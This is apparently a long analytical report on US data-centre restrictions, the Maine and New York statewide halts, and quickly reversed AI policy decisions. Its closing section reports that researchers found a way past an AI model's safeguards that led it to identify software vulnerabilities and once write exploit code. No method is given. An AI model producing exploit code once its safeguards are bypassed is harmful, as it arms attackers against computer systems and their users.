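Among counties with a project, 27% adopted a restriction (189 of 703), compared with 10% of those without one (256 of 2,519). Counties without a project make up 57.5% of the adopters only because there are so many of them. Flagging every county with a project would have caught 42% of the adopters, but 73% of the flags would have been false alarms.

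Some of the 256 counties may have had a project that no public list included. In Harwood, North Dakota, the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer in July 2025, and the project became public in August. Elsewhere, officials acted before any developer did. The executive of Harford County, Maryland, proposed a ban because the county lacked the electricity to supply very large data centres, according to News From The States.

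Miklian's main model follows each county month by month from January 2017 to October 2026. The outcome is 1 in the month of the county's first restriction and 0 in every month before it, after which the county drops out. In percentage points, the chance of a first restriction in a given month is

P = α + 1.76a + 0.38b + 0.49c.

α is the rate that month for counties with no project announced so far. The terms a, b and c equal 1 in months 0–5, 6–11 and 12 onward after the first announcement, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The extra risk is concentrated in the first six months. Over the whole period after an announcement, it averages 0.89 points a month, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.25. Comparing only counties in the same state and month still gives an average of 0.81, so statewide waves like Ohio's don't explain the extra risk.

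An extra 1.76 percentage points a month adds up to about 10% over six months. In the raw data, 33 of the 274 counties with a dated first announcement (about one in eight) adopted a restriction in those six months. So even during the riskiest period, the better guess for any one county was that it would not adopt a restriction.

The announcement of a data centre project probably raised a county's risk of adopting a first restriction about threefold, or somewhat more. This estimate assumes that counties without projects followed the national timing, which puts their risk in 2026 at roughly 0.9% a month. Using the average for the whole period, about 0.1% a month, would exaggerate the increase because that average includes years when almost no county adopted a restriction.

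The estimate doesn't prove that announcements cause restrictions. Developers decide when to announce a project, sometimes after residents have found out, and nine counties adopted their first restriction before the announcement. The model also includes only 274 of the 703 counties with projects, presumably because most of the others have no usable announcement date.

### Shared groups and local news

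Restrictions might spread because the same opposition group works in several counties and carries a draft ordinance from one to the next. To test this, Miklian counted, for each county and month, how many connected counties had adopted their first restriction in the previous three months. Where connected counties had done so, the raw rates of first restrictions were high compared with the overall rate of about one per 900 county-months.

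| Link to a recent adopter | County-months ending in a first restriction | Estimated increase (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared group, neighbouring county | 5 of 54 | 5.76 | −1.22 to 12.73 |
| Shared group, no common border | 14 of 202 | 1.41 | −0.15 to 2.97 |
| Shared news website, no common border | 9 of 280 | 0.88 | −0.90 to 2.67 |

All three intervals include zero. The estimate for neighbours with a shared group rests on five adoptions, and Miklian calls that test inconclusive, although the paper's abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect". Groups also have good reason to work where officials are already receptive, which would produce the same pattern without any influence.

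The record of which groups worked where is also poor. Language models checked 100 entries against excerpts from their sources. The excerpts fully backed up the named group in only seven entries, and partly did so in another ten. Random errors like these usually hide a real link rather than create one, so restrictions may still have spread through shared groups. In Maryland, moratoriums went from one county in late 2025 to nine counties and Baltimore, according to *Maryland Counties Are Pressing "Pause" on Data Centers*, by the campaign group CCAN Action Fund. This looks like spread from county to county, but the counties also faced rising electricity demand in the state at the same time, which could also explain the pattern.

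Miklian also claims too much about local news in the abstract, suggesting that access to local media triggers more successful resistance. Reporters had covered a project by the month it was first recorded in 60% of counties with at least three local outlets and in 40% of counties with fewer. Citizen action was also more common in counties with coverage (22 of 95) than in those without it (9 of 96). But over the next five months, counties with coverage adopted restrictions at about the same rate (11 of 82) as those without it (10 of 82).

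This is the study's closest test of whether places with more activism restrict more often, and the difference is about one point. With so few counties, the data are compatible with a true difference of ten points in either direction. Citizen action may also be on record only because journalists covered the project.

### Construction after early restrictions

Miklian found that more data centre projects started construction where people had organised before the vote. Miklian had expected fewer, which is what should happen if protest leads to restrictions and restrictions stop data centres.

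The test uses 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, the county adopted a restriction in the announcement month or the five months after it. By October 2026, 18 of those 110 (16%) had started construction, compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%). Most of that gap arises because developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left them ten months at most to start building. Comparing projects announced in the same month and adjusting for size changes the difference from −31 percentage points to −7.9, with an interval from −16.75 to 1.99. Miklian got similar results with three-, nine- and twelve-month windows, and every interval included zero.

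Miklian then split the 110 projects by whether any opposition was on record in the county before its first restriction.

| Projects in counties with an early restriction | Construction started | Difference from the other 788 projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition on record first | 17 of 71 (24%) | −1.35 points |
| No opposition on record first | 1 of 39 (3%) | −20.16 points |

The two groups differ by 18.8 points (interval 6.7 to 31.1). This is one of the few clear differences in the paper, but also one of the hardest to interpret.

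Protest may come later in a project's life. A permit application gives residents a specific proposal to oppose, but by then a new restriction may not apply to the developer. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for 180 days in March 2026 but kept the old rules for two projects already seeking permits. Independence, Missouri, exempted the one project under review. Both restrictions could have followed public pressure and still let the disputed project go ahead. Where councils acted before any recorded objection, many of the projects may have been barely past the announcement stage.

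The dates also undermine any claim that restrictions stopped construction. Of the 18 projects that started, 15 have no known start month, two began before the restriction and one began after it. Of the 24 cancelled projects, eight were cancelled after the restriction, ten before it and six in the same month. A developer who has run out of money or can't get a grid connection will cancel with or without a restriction.

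Opposition came first for 71 of the 110 projects (65%), but this doesn't show how well protest predicts a restriction, because it leaves out the counties where people objected and the council did nothing.

### Reconciling the November ballots

The published totals for the local data centre votes of 3 November 2026 disagree.

| Count | Measures | Won by the restrictive side | States | Includes Harwood |
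|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miklian | 42 | 42 | 8 | No |
| Ballotpedia | 41 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Lundry | 47 | 46 | 10 | Yes |

CNBC also counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The longest list, with 47 measures, is in the pollster Alex Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Lundry classed five of them as process rules that never mention data centres, such as a public vote on large developments. The other 42 also match Miklian's exactly by type, with 26 binding restrictions, six votes on particular projects and ten advisory questions. Harwood was one of the five process rules, so Miklian's perfect record probably comes from counting only questions explicitly about data centres.

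The totals of 41 and 42 are close by coincidence, because the lists contain different measures. Lundry includes seven moratoriums in Maine, while *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) mentions only three from Ballotpedia's list. This may explain some of the remaining difference between the lists.

Miklian's abstract also describes all 42 questions as data centre proposals that voters rejected, but only 13 were proposals to allow or endorse development. The other 29 were proposals for a restriction, which voters supported.

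### What happened in Harwood

Voters in Harwood, a city of fewer than 1,000 people, rejected the proposed rule by 325 votes to 105. The rule would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Greenwood notes that it would not have affected the data centre Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor argued that the rule would burden other businesses and cost too much for a small city.

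Residents behind the measure blamed the campaign against it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers, and that a supporter of the measure complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the rule sound more burdensome. Governing reported that a ban in Monterey Park, California, passed earlier in the year with no formal opposition, after the developer had withdrawn.

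The wording of Harwood's measure explains part of the result. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 81% of the vote on advisory questions about wanting data centres, 79% on particular projects, 74% on moratoriums and 57% on process rules other than Harwood's. A forecaster who knew only the type of question should have expected a much closer vote in Harwood than elsewhere, but not a three-to-one defeat for the restrictive side. The organised campaign is a plausible reason for the rest, but one town isn't enough evidence to establish that.

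The Harwood vote is weak evidence of an industry win, because voters there only declined to add a procedure. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, by contrast, overturned four rezonings for a data centre by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

### Party lean

Miklian matched 2024 presidential election results to 38 of the 39 places that voted. Twenty-nine had voted Republican and nine Democratic, and the restrictive side won in all 38. Restrictions won 80% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump took 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Harris took 65%.

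Many of the measures were in small Ohio communities, and small communities tend to vote Republican, so the excess of Republican places doesn't show that Republicans dislike data centres more. A CBS News exit poll that Lundry cites found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Party helps predict the size of the majority, but it did not help predict which side won in November because opposition was so broad.

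However, the ballots are a biased sample of places. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and that a judge ruled that the tax incentives in Independence could not go to a referendum. A vote usually happens where opponents are organised enough to force one or a council expects to win one, so the near-perfect record can't be applied to a county picked at random.

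### Electricity bills, secrecy and the industry's explanation

Companies mostly treat the opposition as a problem of local benefits and communication. Applied Digital told Rogelberg (2026, *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*) that its projects can seem fast but involve many community conversations, well beyond what the law requires. Harwood residents said they had about three weeks' notice before construction began. After the election, OpenAI began rebranding data centres as "compute campuses" and companies promised more community benefits. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said the Monterey Park vote signalled that the area was "closed for business".

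An OpenAI-funded survey supports part of this explanation. Higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%. Lundry infers that data centres were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could vote against. In the same survey, though, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves. Compensating residents for higher power bills doesn't give them a say. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired.

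The pollsters OpenAI paid also tested how much question wording matters. They asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Using exit polls as a warning sign therefore requires knowing which question the pollster asked.

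Research on other industries suggests that restrictions also depend on who profits. Miklian cites Fedor Dokshin's 2016 study of New York towns, where residents were more likely to win a ban on fracking if they worried about nearby drilling and few local landowners stood to earn from gas leases. The same could apply to data centres, since a project that needs one large farm enriches only one family. Miklian also cites a 2026 study by Reece, Rauh and Simko, which found that residents who speak at public meetings are less supportive of data centres than their local officials are. That gap would be a better warning sign than a march, because officials hear residents' objections at meetings before they vote.

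Developers can also sue. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after two weeks, when a developer sought $100 million in damages and argued that Texas counties generally lack zoning powers. The developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Rescissions have been rare so far. Of the 603 restrictions in Miklian's data, six were rescinded and 19 expired, but most of the 603 were less than a year old.

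### The forecast from the end of 2025

Of the 69 restrictions on record at the end of 2025, 58 dated from that year. A forecaster who extended the 2025 pace would have expected about 48 more by October 2026, but 534 followed. Extrapolating the growth rate would have been better, but the forecast would have been very sensitive to the small number of restrictions in 2024. If five of the 11 earlier restrictions came in 2024, repeating the growth from 2024 to 2025 would have given about 670 restrictions in 2026. If seven did, it would have given about 480.

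Miklian's model would not have solved this problem. Its α is the national rate in each month, which researchers can estimate only once the month is over. The model estimates how much riskier a county becomes after an announcement, but most of the change in 2026 came from α, which rose in counties with and without projects. Even the 1.76 points would have been hard to estimate in December 2025, because most of the early restrictions that estimate relies on had not happened yet.

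The data were more useful a few months later. Bommarito's April 2026 update showed moratoriums rising steeply, and anyone who revised a forecast each month could have tracked the rise. On 7 April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a public vote on large tax-funded developments by 66% to 34%. Ballotpedia then listed only five local measures on data centres for the year, in four states. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted from the Port Washington result that opponents would win most later votes, but not that there would be more than 40 in November.

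## Why did New York pause large data centres when Maine did not?

A developer who meets a local restriction can often build in the next county, but a statewide halt removes that option. Two legislatures, Maine's and New York's, passed bills for one in the first half of 2026. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed hers in April, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, left hers unsigned and ordered a narrower halt in July. Both governors were Democrats, both legislatures had Democratic majorities, and campaigners in both states complained about electricity bills and water. These similarities make the two states unusually good to compare, though comparing two states can't establish a cause.

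### Maine's veto

Maine's LD 307 would have banned data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027 (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). The bill went to committee on 30 January 2025 and passed on 14 April 2026, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate (LegiScan, 2026, *ME LD307*). Governor Mills vetoed it ten days later.

Governor Janet Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" in her office's statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and Mills expected the data centre to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. According to Industrial Info, she had taken the same position on the exemption while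 the bill was moving through the legislature, so the legislators who passed it without one had been warned.

The project had few supporters, but they mattered to Mills, a long-time resident of the surrounding county. Jay's governing board and three county commissioners asked her to veto the bill, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. The developer had solicited some of this support, asking for local letters to give Mills "cover", according to emails reported by O'Connor (2026) in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*.

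Melanie Sachs, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, disputed the case for the exemption. She told the House that some of the project's permits were for an earlier scheme, and that town officials had learned of the data centre only after she introduced her bill. Mills wrote that the town had worked on the project for two years. Either way, the halt threatened the project, because it would have covered most of 2027, when the data centre company planned to develop the site.

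On 29 April, 72 members of the Maine House voted to override the veto and 65 to uphold it (Maine House of Representatives, *Roll Call No. 828V*, 2026). An override takes two-thirds of the members voting, which was 92 that day. The figure of 101 in Common Dreams is two-thirds of all 151 seats. The 13 absent members could not have saved the bill, because if they had all voted to override, the total would have been 85 out of 150, still 15 short.

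*Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* (Kail) also reports a Senate vote of 20 to 11, but the bill's official history contains no such vote. The House result was enough to keep the veto in place (The Maine Wire, 2026). Sachs had predicted that the override would fail, because the bill had never had two-thirds support in either chamber.

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, signed a law excluding data centres from the state's business tax incentives and created a 15-member council to study them. A forecasting question about whether Maine would restrict support for data centres in 2026 would therefore have resolved yes, even though one about a moratorium would have resolved no.

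### New York's order

New York's campaign started later than Maine's and moved faster. Legislators proposed a three-year freeze on state and local approvals in February 2026 (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). Supporters rallied at the Capitol in Albany in May, and more legislators signed on as sponsors (WXXI News, 2026, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*). A new bill for a one-year halt appeared late on 1 June. The Senate passed it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 on 4 June, in the final hours of the session (Best Law Firms, 2026, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*).

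New York's votes, unlike Maine's, were large enough to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of all seats in each chamber, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. This probably put little, if any, pressure on Hochul, because legislators would have had to return to Albany to override her, and they rarely do.

Hochul gave mixed signals in public. In early June she still preferred to leave the decision to local governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. The day before the vote, she said she would look at the one-year halt while "knowing that the status quo can't continue", as Newsday reported. Forty days after the vote, she signed Executive Order 62.

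The order applies to data centres of 50 megawatts or more, and the bill to those of 20 or more. Assembly member Anna Kelles, who sponsored the February bill, noted other differences in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. The bill would create a separate class of utility customer so that data centres pay the costs they cause, while the order only tells regulators to consider ways of dealing with those costs. The bill would also require a broader environmental review, covering farmland, public health and electronic waste.

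Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, explained in September that Hochul often leaves controversial bills until late in the year. She won re-election in November. On 2 December the moratorium bill was still on its way to her desk, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. New York therefore has a halt but no moratorium law.

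The halt could be short, because it ends when the state completes its environmental review. Climate Families NY's *Gov. Hochul*, a call to a rally outside her Manhattan office, accuses her of rushing the review. Campaigners who want the bill signed have a reason to call the order weak, but the state does control how long the review takes.

### Coding the two coalitions

| | Maine | New York |
|---|---|---|
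| Breadth | Environmental and local-control advocates, mostly Democratic legislators | Environmental, consumer and community groups, upstate residents, mostly Democratic legislators |
| Duration before the governor decided | Almost 15 months from the bill's arrival in committee | Just over 5 months from the first bill |
| Composition: allies of the governor in favour | Most Democratic legislators | Most Democratic legislators |
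| Composition: groups against | Officials in the governor's home county, developer, most Republican legislators | State business council, pipe trades union |
| Governor's next election | US Senate primary, June 2026 | Re-election, November 2026 |
| Projects at stake | One that the governor wanted | 39 applications |
| Share of votes for the bill | 56% House, 62% Senate | 72% Assembly, 73% Senate |

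**Duration** would have favoured Maine's campaign, which lost despite having the older bill. A bill's age is a rough measure of campaign length, since a bill can sit in committee for months without anyone campaigning for it. LegiScan shows no hearing or vote on Maine's bill, LD 307, between June 2025 and February 2026. But even counting from February 2026 in both states, New York's campaign had only about three months more than Maine's, and it had won over the legislature by early June.

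**Breadth** was similar and fairly low. Of the seven groups listed as sponsors of the December rally in New York, five work mainly on climate or the environment, one is a public interest research group and one organises in low-income communities. The effective number of kinds of group is 1/(0.71² + 0.14² + 0.14²), or about 1.8. The list was incomplete and postdates the order, so it is a poor record of the coalition Hochul faced in July, but the groups that campaigned in the spring look much the same.

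New York's larger majorities mostly reflect the number of seats Democrats held, rather than broader support. Democrats held over two-thirds of New York's Assembly but only about half of Maine's House. Maine's override vote was largely along party lines, with only a few members of each party crossing over. If Maine's campaign had been broad enough to persuade twenty of the members who voted against the override, it could have overridden Mills's veto.

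Who took part explains more, if we count the people who wanted data centres. In Maine, they were officials from a town in the governor's own county, and the town had lost its main employer. In New York, the opponents of a halt were larger organisations with a more general complaint. Ed Nadeau, the president of the state's pipe trades association, worried about losing construction jobs for twelve months but had no objection to the rest of the bill, according to News From The States. Hochul's 50-megawatt threshold and the order's lack of detailed mandates also spared businesses some of what they disliked.

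### Elections, bills and jobs

Both governors faced an election, so an approaching election is a poor guide by itself, as it was with nuclear power in France. Hochul's election may explain her change of position. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that Democrats in Albany acknowledged a need to address voters' concerns about data centres before November. Mills could not run for governor again because of term limits, and had entered the Democratic primary for the US Senate. Less than seven weeks before that primary, she vetoed a bill that most Democratic legislators supported.

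Electricity costs were an issue in both states but probably looked more urgent in New York. Developers there had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the grid by May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025, according to Linklaters (2026). New York's record peak demand is about 34 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places, but the requests could still alarm electricity customers. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* argued that one in four New Yorkers already could not afford their electricity bills.

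Jobs mattered most when they were tied to a particular place. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the investment that Hochul's order stopped at almost twenty times the value of the Jay project, so the money at stake alone doesn't explain why New York paused and Maine did not. The Jay project had a named town, a closed mill and local officials who wrote letters, while New York's losses were spread over many sites and were much less visible.

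New York also had little to lose from a pause by national standards. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reported that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. A governor of Virginia would risk offending a far larger industry, so New York's order is weak evidence about the chance of a similar one there.

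### Fifteen proposals and one halt

Fourteen other states were considering a pause when New York's legislature voted, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Newsday. Of the roughly fifteen states with proposals, including New York, two had passed a bill by mid-July and one had a halt in force. The base rate for a halt is therefore about 7%, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

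The forecast should change as a bill advances. Let s be the chance that a legislature passes a halt, g the chance that the governor then accepts or orders one, and v the chance that legislators override a governor who refuses. The chance of a statewide halt is

s × [g + (1 − g) × v].

The formula gives about 7% when s is 2/15, g is 1/2 and v is close to zero. Once a bill has passed, s becomes 1 and the chance rises to about 50%, although an estimate of g from two governors is little more than a guess. The formula also doesn't account for legislators being less likely to spend time on a bill they expect the governor to veto.

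Milder rules were not certain to pass either. Vermont's governor vetoed data centre regulations (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*). In Illinois, negotiations over water, energy and transparency rules broke down in the autumn session (Dougherty, 2026, *Data center inaction*). Linklaters counted more than 300 bills related to data centres in over 30 states in 2026, so a bill's existence is a very weak warning sign.

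### A national coalition with different demands

National opposition to data centres is much broader than the campaigns in either state. It includes environmental groups on the left such as Food & Water Watch, which want long moratoriums, and HumansFirst on the right, which coordinated the July protests. Inside Climate News reported that a Gallup poll published in May found nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, including over 60% of Republicans.

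According to one finding, only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, though the figure must depend heavily on what counts as near. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Dover-Foxcroft considered a six-month ban although a project there was unlikely. Opposition that doesn't depend on a local project can spread to more places, but people without a project nearby may also be easier to satisfy with a symbolic measure.

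The coalition agrees on much less than the polls suggest. HumansFirst's leaders did not support a moratorium like New York's, and Maine's statewide bill failed because most Republican legislators voted to uphold the veto. A resident can oppose a data centre next door and still want the town, not the state, to decide. In November, voters in eight Maine towns easily approved local bans (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*).

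In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national halt on new data centres until federal safeguards are in place. President Trump supports building more of them. He signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits and later proposed a "data center dividend" for residents. A national halt would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so it is very unlikely to become law while he is president, even if many groups support it.

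In the 2026 midterms, data centres mattered more in local ballots than in races for Congress. Hochul won re-election with her order pausing large data centres in force, but that doesn't show the order helped her.

### Pauses that protest did not cause

Ireland and Denmark show that unelected officials can restrict data centres. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether an area had spare capacity before connecting a data centre there. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then in effect stopped new connections around Dublin. Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again but required large data centres to provide their own generation or storage.

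Irish campaigners had objected to data centres for years, but the country's first national protest against them took place in November 2026, five years after the regulator's decision. A forecaster who watched only the opposition would have had little warning of that decision. In Denmark, too, the pause came from the national grid operator, Energinet, because requests for connections had outgrown its network.

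The best warning sign for this kind of pause is the size of the connection queue relative to grid capacity, and operators usually publish both figures. This comparison could help explain New York's pause, since the growing queue gave campaigners an argument and officials a practical reason to act. Some of the apparent effect of protest there may be due to the crowded grid.

### The coalition or the governor?

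The governors explain more of the difference between Maine and New York than the coalitions do. The two coalitions were similar, and Maine's campaign was older, but Governor Mills vetoed the bill and named the single exemption that would have changed her decision. If the legislature had granted it, Maine would have had the country's first statewide halt in April, with the same people campaigning for it. After the veto, Sachs suggested that Mills could freeze permits by executive action, which Governor Hochul did in New York eleven weeks later.

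The breadth of the coalitions may still explain why two legislatures passed a halt when no state had come close before. Both governors also conceded that the complaints were legitimate, which they might not have done if only a few environmental groups had complained. Thirteen of the fifteen proposals had not passed by mid-July, so most of the variation between states arose in legislatures. Finding out whether broader coalitions got bills further would require coding all fifteen campaigns, including those unnoticed outside their states.

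The governor matters most, but the governor's decision is still not easy to predict. A forecaster who relied on what both governors had said would have been right about Mills, who had stated her condition in advance, and wrong about Hochul, who had said the matter belonged to municipalities. A specific condition tied to a specific project is probably better evidence than a general preference, because it is harder for a governor to abandon quietly.

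Hochul's decision on the unsigned New York bill should help show why she issued the July order. Her next election, if she runs, is four years away, and the business groups that opposed the bill in June still oppose it. If she signs it with the 20-megawatt threshold intact, the November election will look like a less important reason for the order. The election will look more important if she vetoes the bill and the environmental review ends within a few months.

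## Which AI decisions were reversed quickly, and who had opposed them?

In Maine and New York, the campaigns for a halt were public months before the governors decided. Governments and legislatures have also changed course on AI after a few weeks or days of opposition, and in one case after no public opposition. Each of the five decisions below reversed something the same government or legislature had earlier backed or allowed. The table includes only groups that had objected by the day of the decision.

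| Decision | Breadth | Composition | Trigger | Duration (days from first mobilisation to reversal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England drops its exam-grading algorithm, 17 August 2020 | High, but only after results day | Students, parents, teachers, opposition parties, governing-party MPs | Publication of results | 4 |
| US Senate removes a ban on state AI laws, 1 July 2025 | High | Republican governors, state officials of both parties, child-safety groups, unions, musicians | Vote on a budget bill | About 50 |
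| South Korea strips AI textbooks of official status, 4 August 2025 | Moderate | Teachers' unions, parents, the party with a parliamentary majority | Election of a new president | About 430 |
| Britain drops its preferred copyright exception, March 2026 | Moderate | Musicians, authors, newspapers, members of the House of Lords | Deadline for a report to Parliament | About 450 |
| US restricts two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | None in public | Officials, acting on a report by Amazon researchers | Discovery of a way past a model's safeguards | No mobilisation |

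South Korea and Britain already had coalitions. The coalition against the Senate's ban formed within weeks, mostly from existing organisations. England had almost no organised opposition until students saw their grades, and nobody was campaigning for the American order. Forecasters could have known the dates of four of the five triggers at least weeks in advance.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's government planned to make AI textbooks, which adjust exercises to each pupil, compulsory in several grades from March 2025. Opponents started a petition to the National Assembly in late May 2024 and collected over 50,000 signatures in a month. Teachers' unions and parents' groups complained about screen time, pupils' data and the rushed schedule. In December 2024 the opposition Democratic Party, which had a majority in the Assembly, passed a bill that downgraded the textbooks to supplementary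 material. The acting president vetoed the bill, but the education ministry let schools choose whether to use the textbooks in the first year.

Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election on 3 June 2025. Two months later, less than one school term after the textbooks reached classrooms, the Assembly passed the downgrade again, ending the compulsory market that publishers had invested in.

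By 4 June 2025, a forecaster could have been confident that the bill would become law, because the party that had already passed it now also held the presidency. In May 2024, a forecaster would have had much less evidence. The presidential term ran until 2027, and the early election came only because President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and lost office. The unions and parents made the bill possible, but its timing depended on a political crisis unrelated to textbooks.

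In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and called this its preferred option. It had proposed an even wider exception in 2022 and abandoned it the following year after the creative industries objected. The opponents were therefore already organised and had won before, which is probably a better warning sign than how long their groups had existed. Musicians released a silent album in protest, newspapers campaigned on their front pages, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill against the government's wishes. The bill, once passed, required a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026.

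The consultation drew 11,514 responses. *Dream Machine*, a book about AI and creative work (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), reports that 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form wanted licensing as the default rule, while 3% supported the government's preferred option. People who answer a copyright consultation often earn their living from copyright, so 88% is a poor estimate of British opinion, but it was a good sign of the trouble ministers would face. The government published these figures in December 2025, three months before it dropped its preferred option.

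The reversal placed no new restrictions on anyone because the exception had never become law. AI companies lost only the prospect of a more favourable rule, so the reversal was not a regulatory shock.

### Seven weeks in the US Senate

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, and about 260 state legislators soon did too. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove the ban.

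The governors' letter was probably the most useful evidence for a forecaster, because the ban needed Republican votes and the governors were prominent Republicans defending their own states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law that protects musicians' voices from AI imitation, agreed to a five-year version on 29 June and dropped the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

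The 99 to 1 margin exaggerates how one-sided the dispute had been. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Under Granovetter's threshold model, we would expect a lopsided final count even if a handful of senators could have changed the outcome the day before. Forecasters therefore can't infer from the margin how likely the result was in June.

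The vote is also an awkward example of a regulatory shock because it left companies subject to state laws they already faced. The dispute continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Four days in England

England cancelled its 2020 school exams because of the pandemic. On 3 April the exams regulator, Ofqual, announced that teachers would submit grades and rank their pupils. Ofqual would then adjust the grades to keep national results broadly in line with earlier years, partly by using each school's past results. The adjustment relied on a statistical formula, not AI in the current sense, but researchers who study disputes over AI routinely include the case.

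Results for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, came out on Thursday 13 August. The formula had put 35.6% of results one grade below the teachers' grades, 3.3% two below and 0.2% three below, according to *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023). Students held protests. On Friday, lawyers for 18-year-old Curtis Parfitt-Ford, working with the campaign group Foxglove, sent the government a legal letter (Leigh Day, *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading*, 2020). By Sunday morning, a crowdfunding appeal for another legal claim, on behalf of six pupils, had raised £40,000, PoliticsHome reported. Parents lobbied their MPs, and a growing number of Conservative MPs asked their own government to reconsider, according to Gulf Today's *Angry students force UK government U turn over virus hit exams* (2020).

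On Saturday the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised "no U-turn, no change", according to Reaction's *Pressure builds for Williamson resignation as government U-turns over A-level results disaster*. On Monday he announced that students would get the grades their teachers had given them, or the formula's grade if it was higher. The UK government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, attributed the change to anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated.

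A broad coalition opposed the algorithm by the end, but a forecaster counting opponents on 12 August would have found few. Some experts and MPs had warned that it would be unfair to pupils at weaker schools, though there was no mass campaign. Social media would have given only three days' warning. Heaton and colleagues, who studied 18,239 tweets about the algorithm, cite an earlier analysis of the same tweets in which sentiment turned sharply more negative on 14 August.

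Other evidence was available earlier. Scotland had used a similar method, published its results on 4 August and abandoned the method a week later, two days before England's results day. Ofqual could also calculate in advance how many grades its formula would lower. The decision was fairly easy to reverse, because the government already had teachers' grades to use instead. It also faced a deadline of 20 August, when results were due for GCSEs, the exams that 16-year-olds take.

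On 12 August, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) still defended the method as the fairest available. A forecaster who gave that statement much weight would have done worse than one who assumed England would follow Scotland.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

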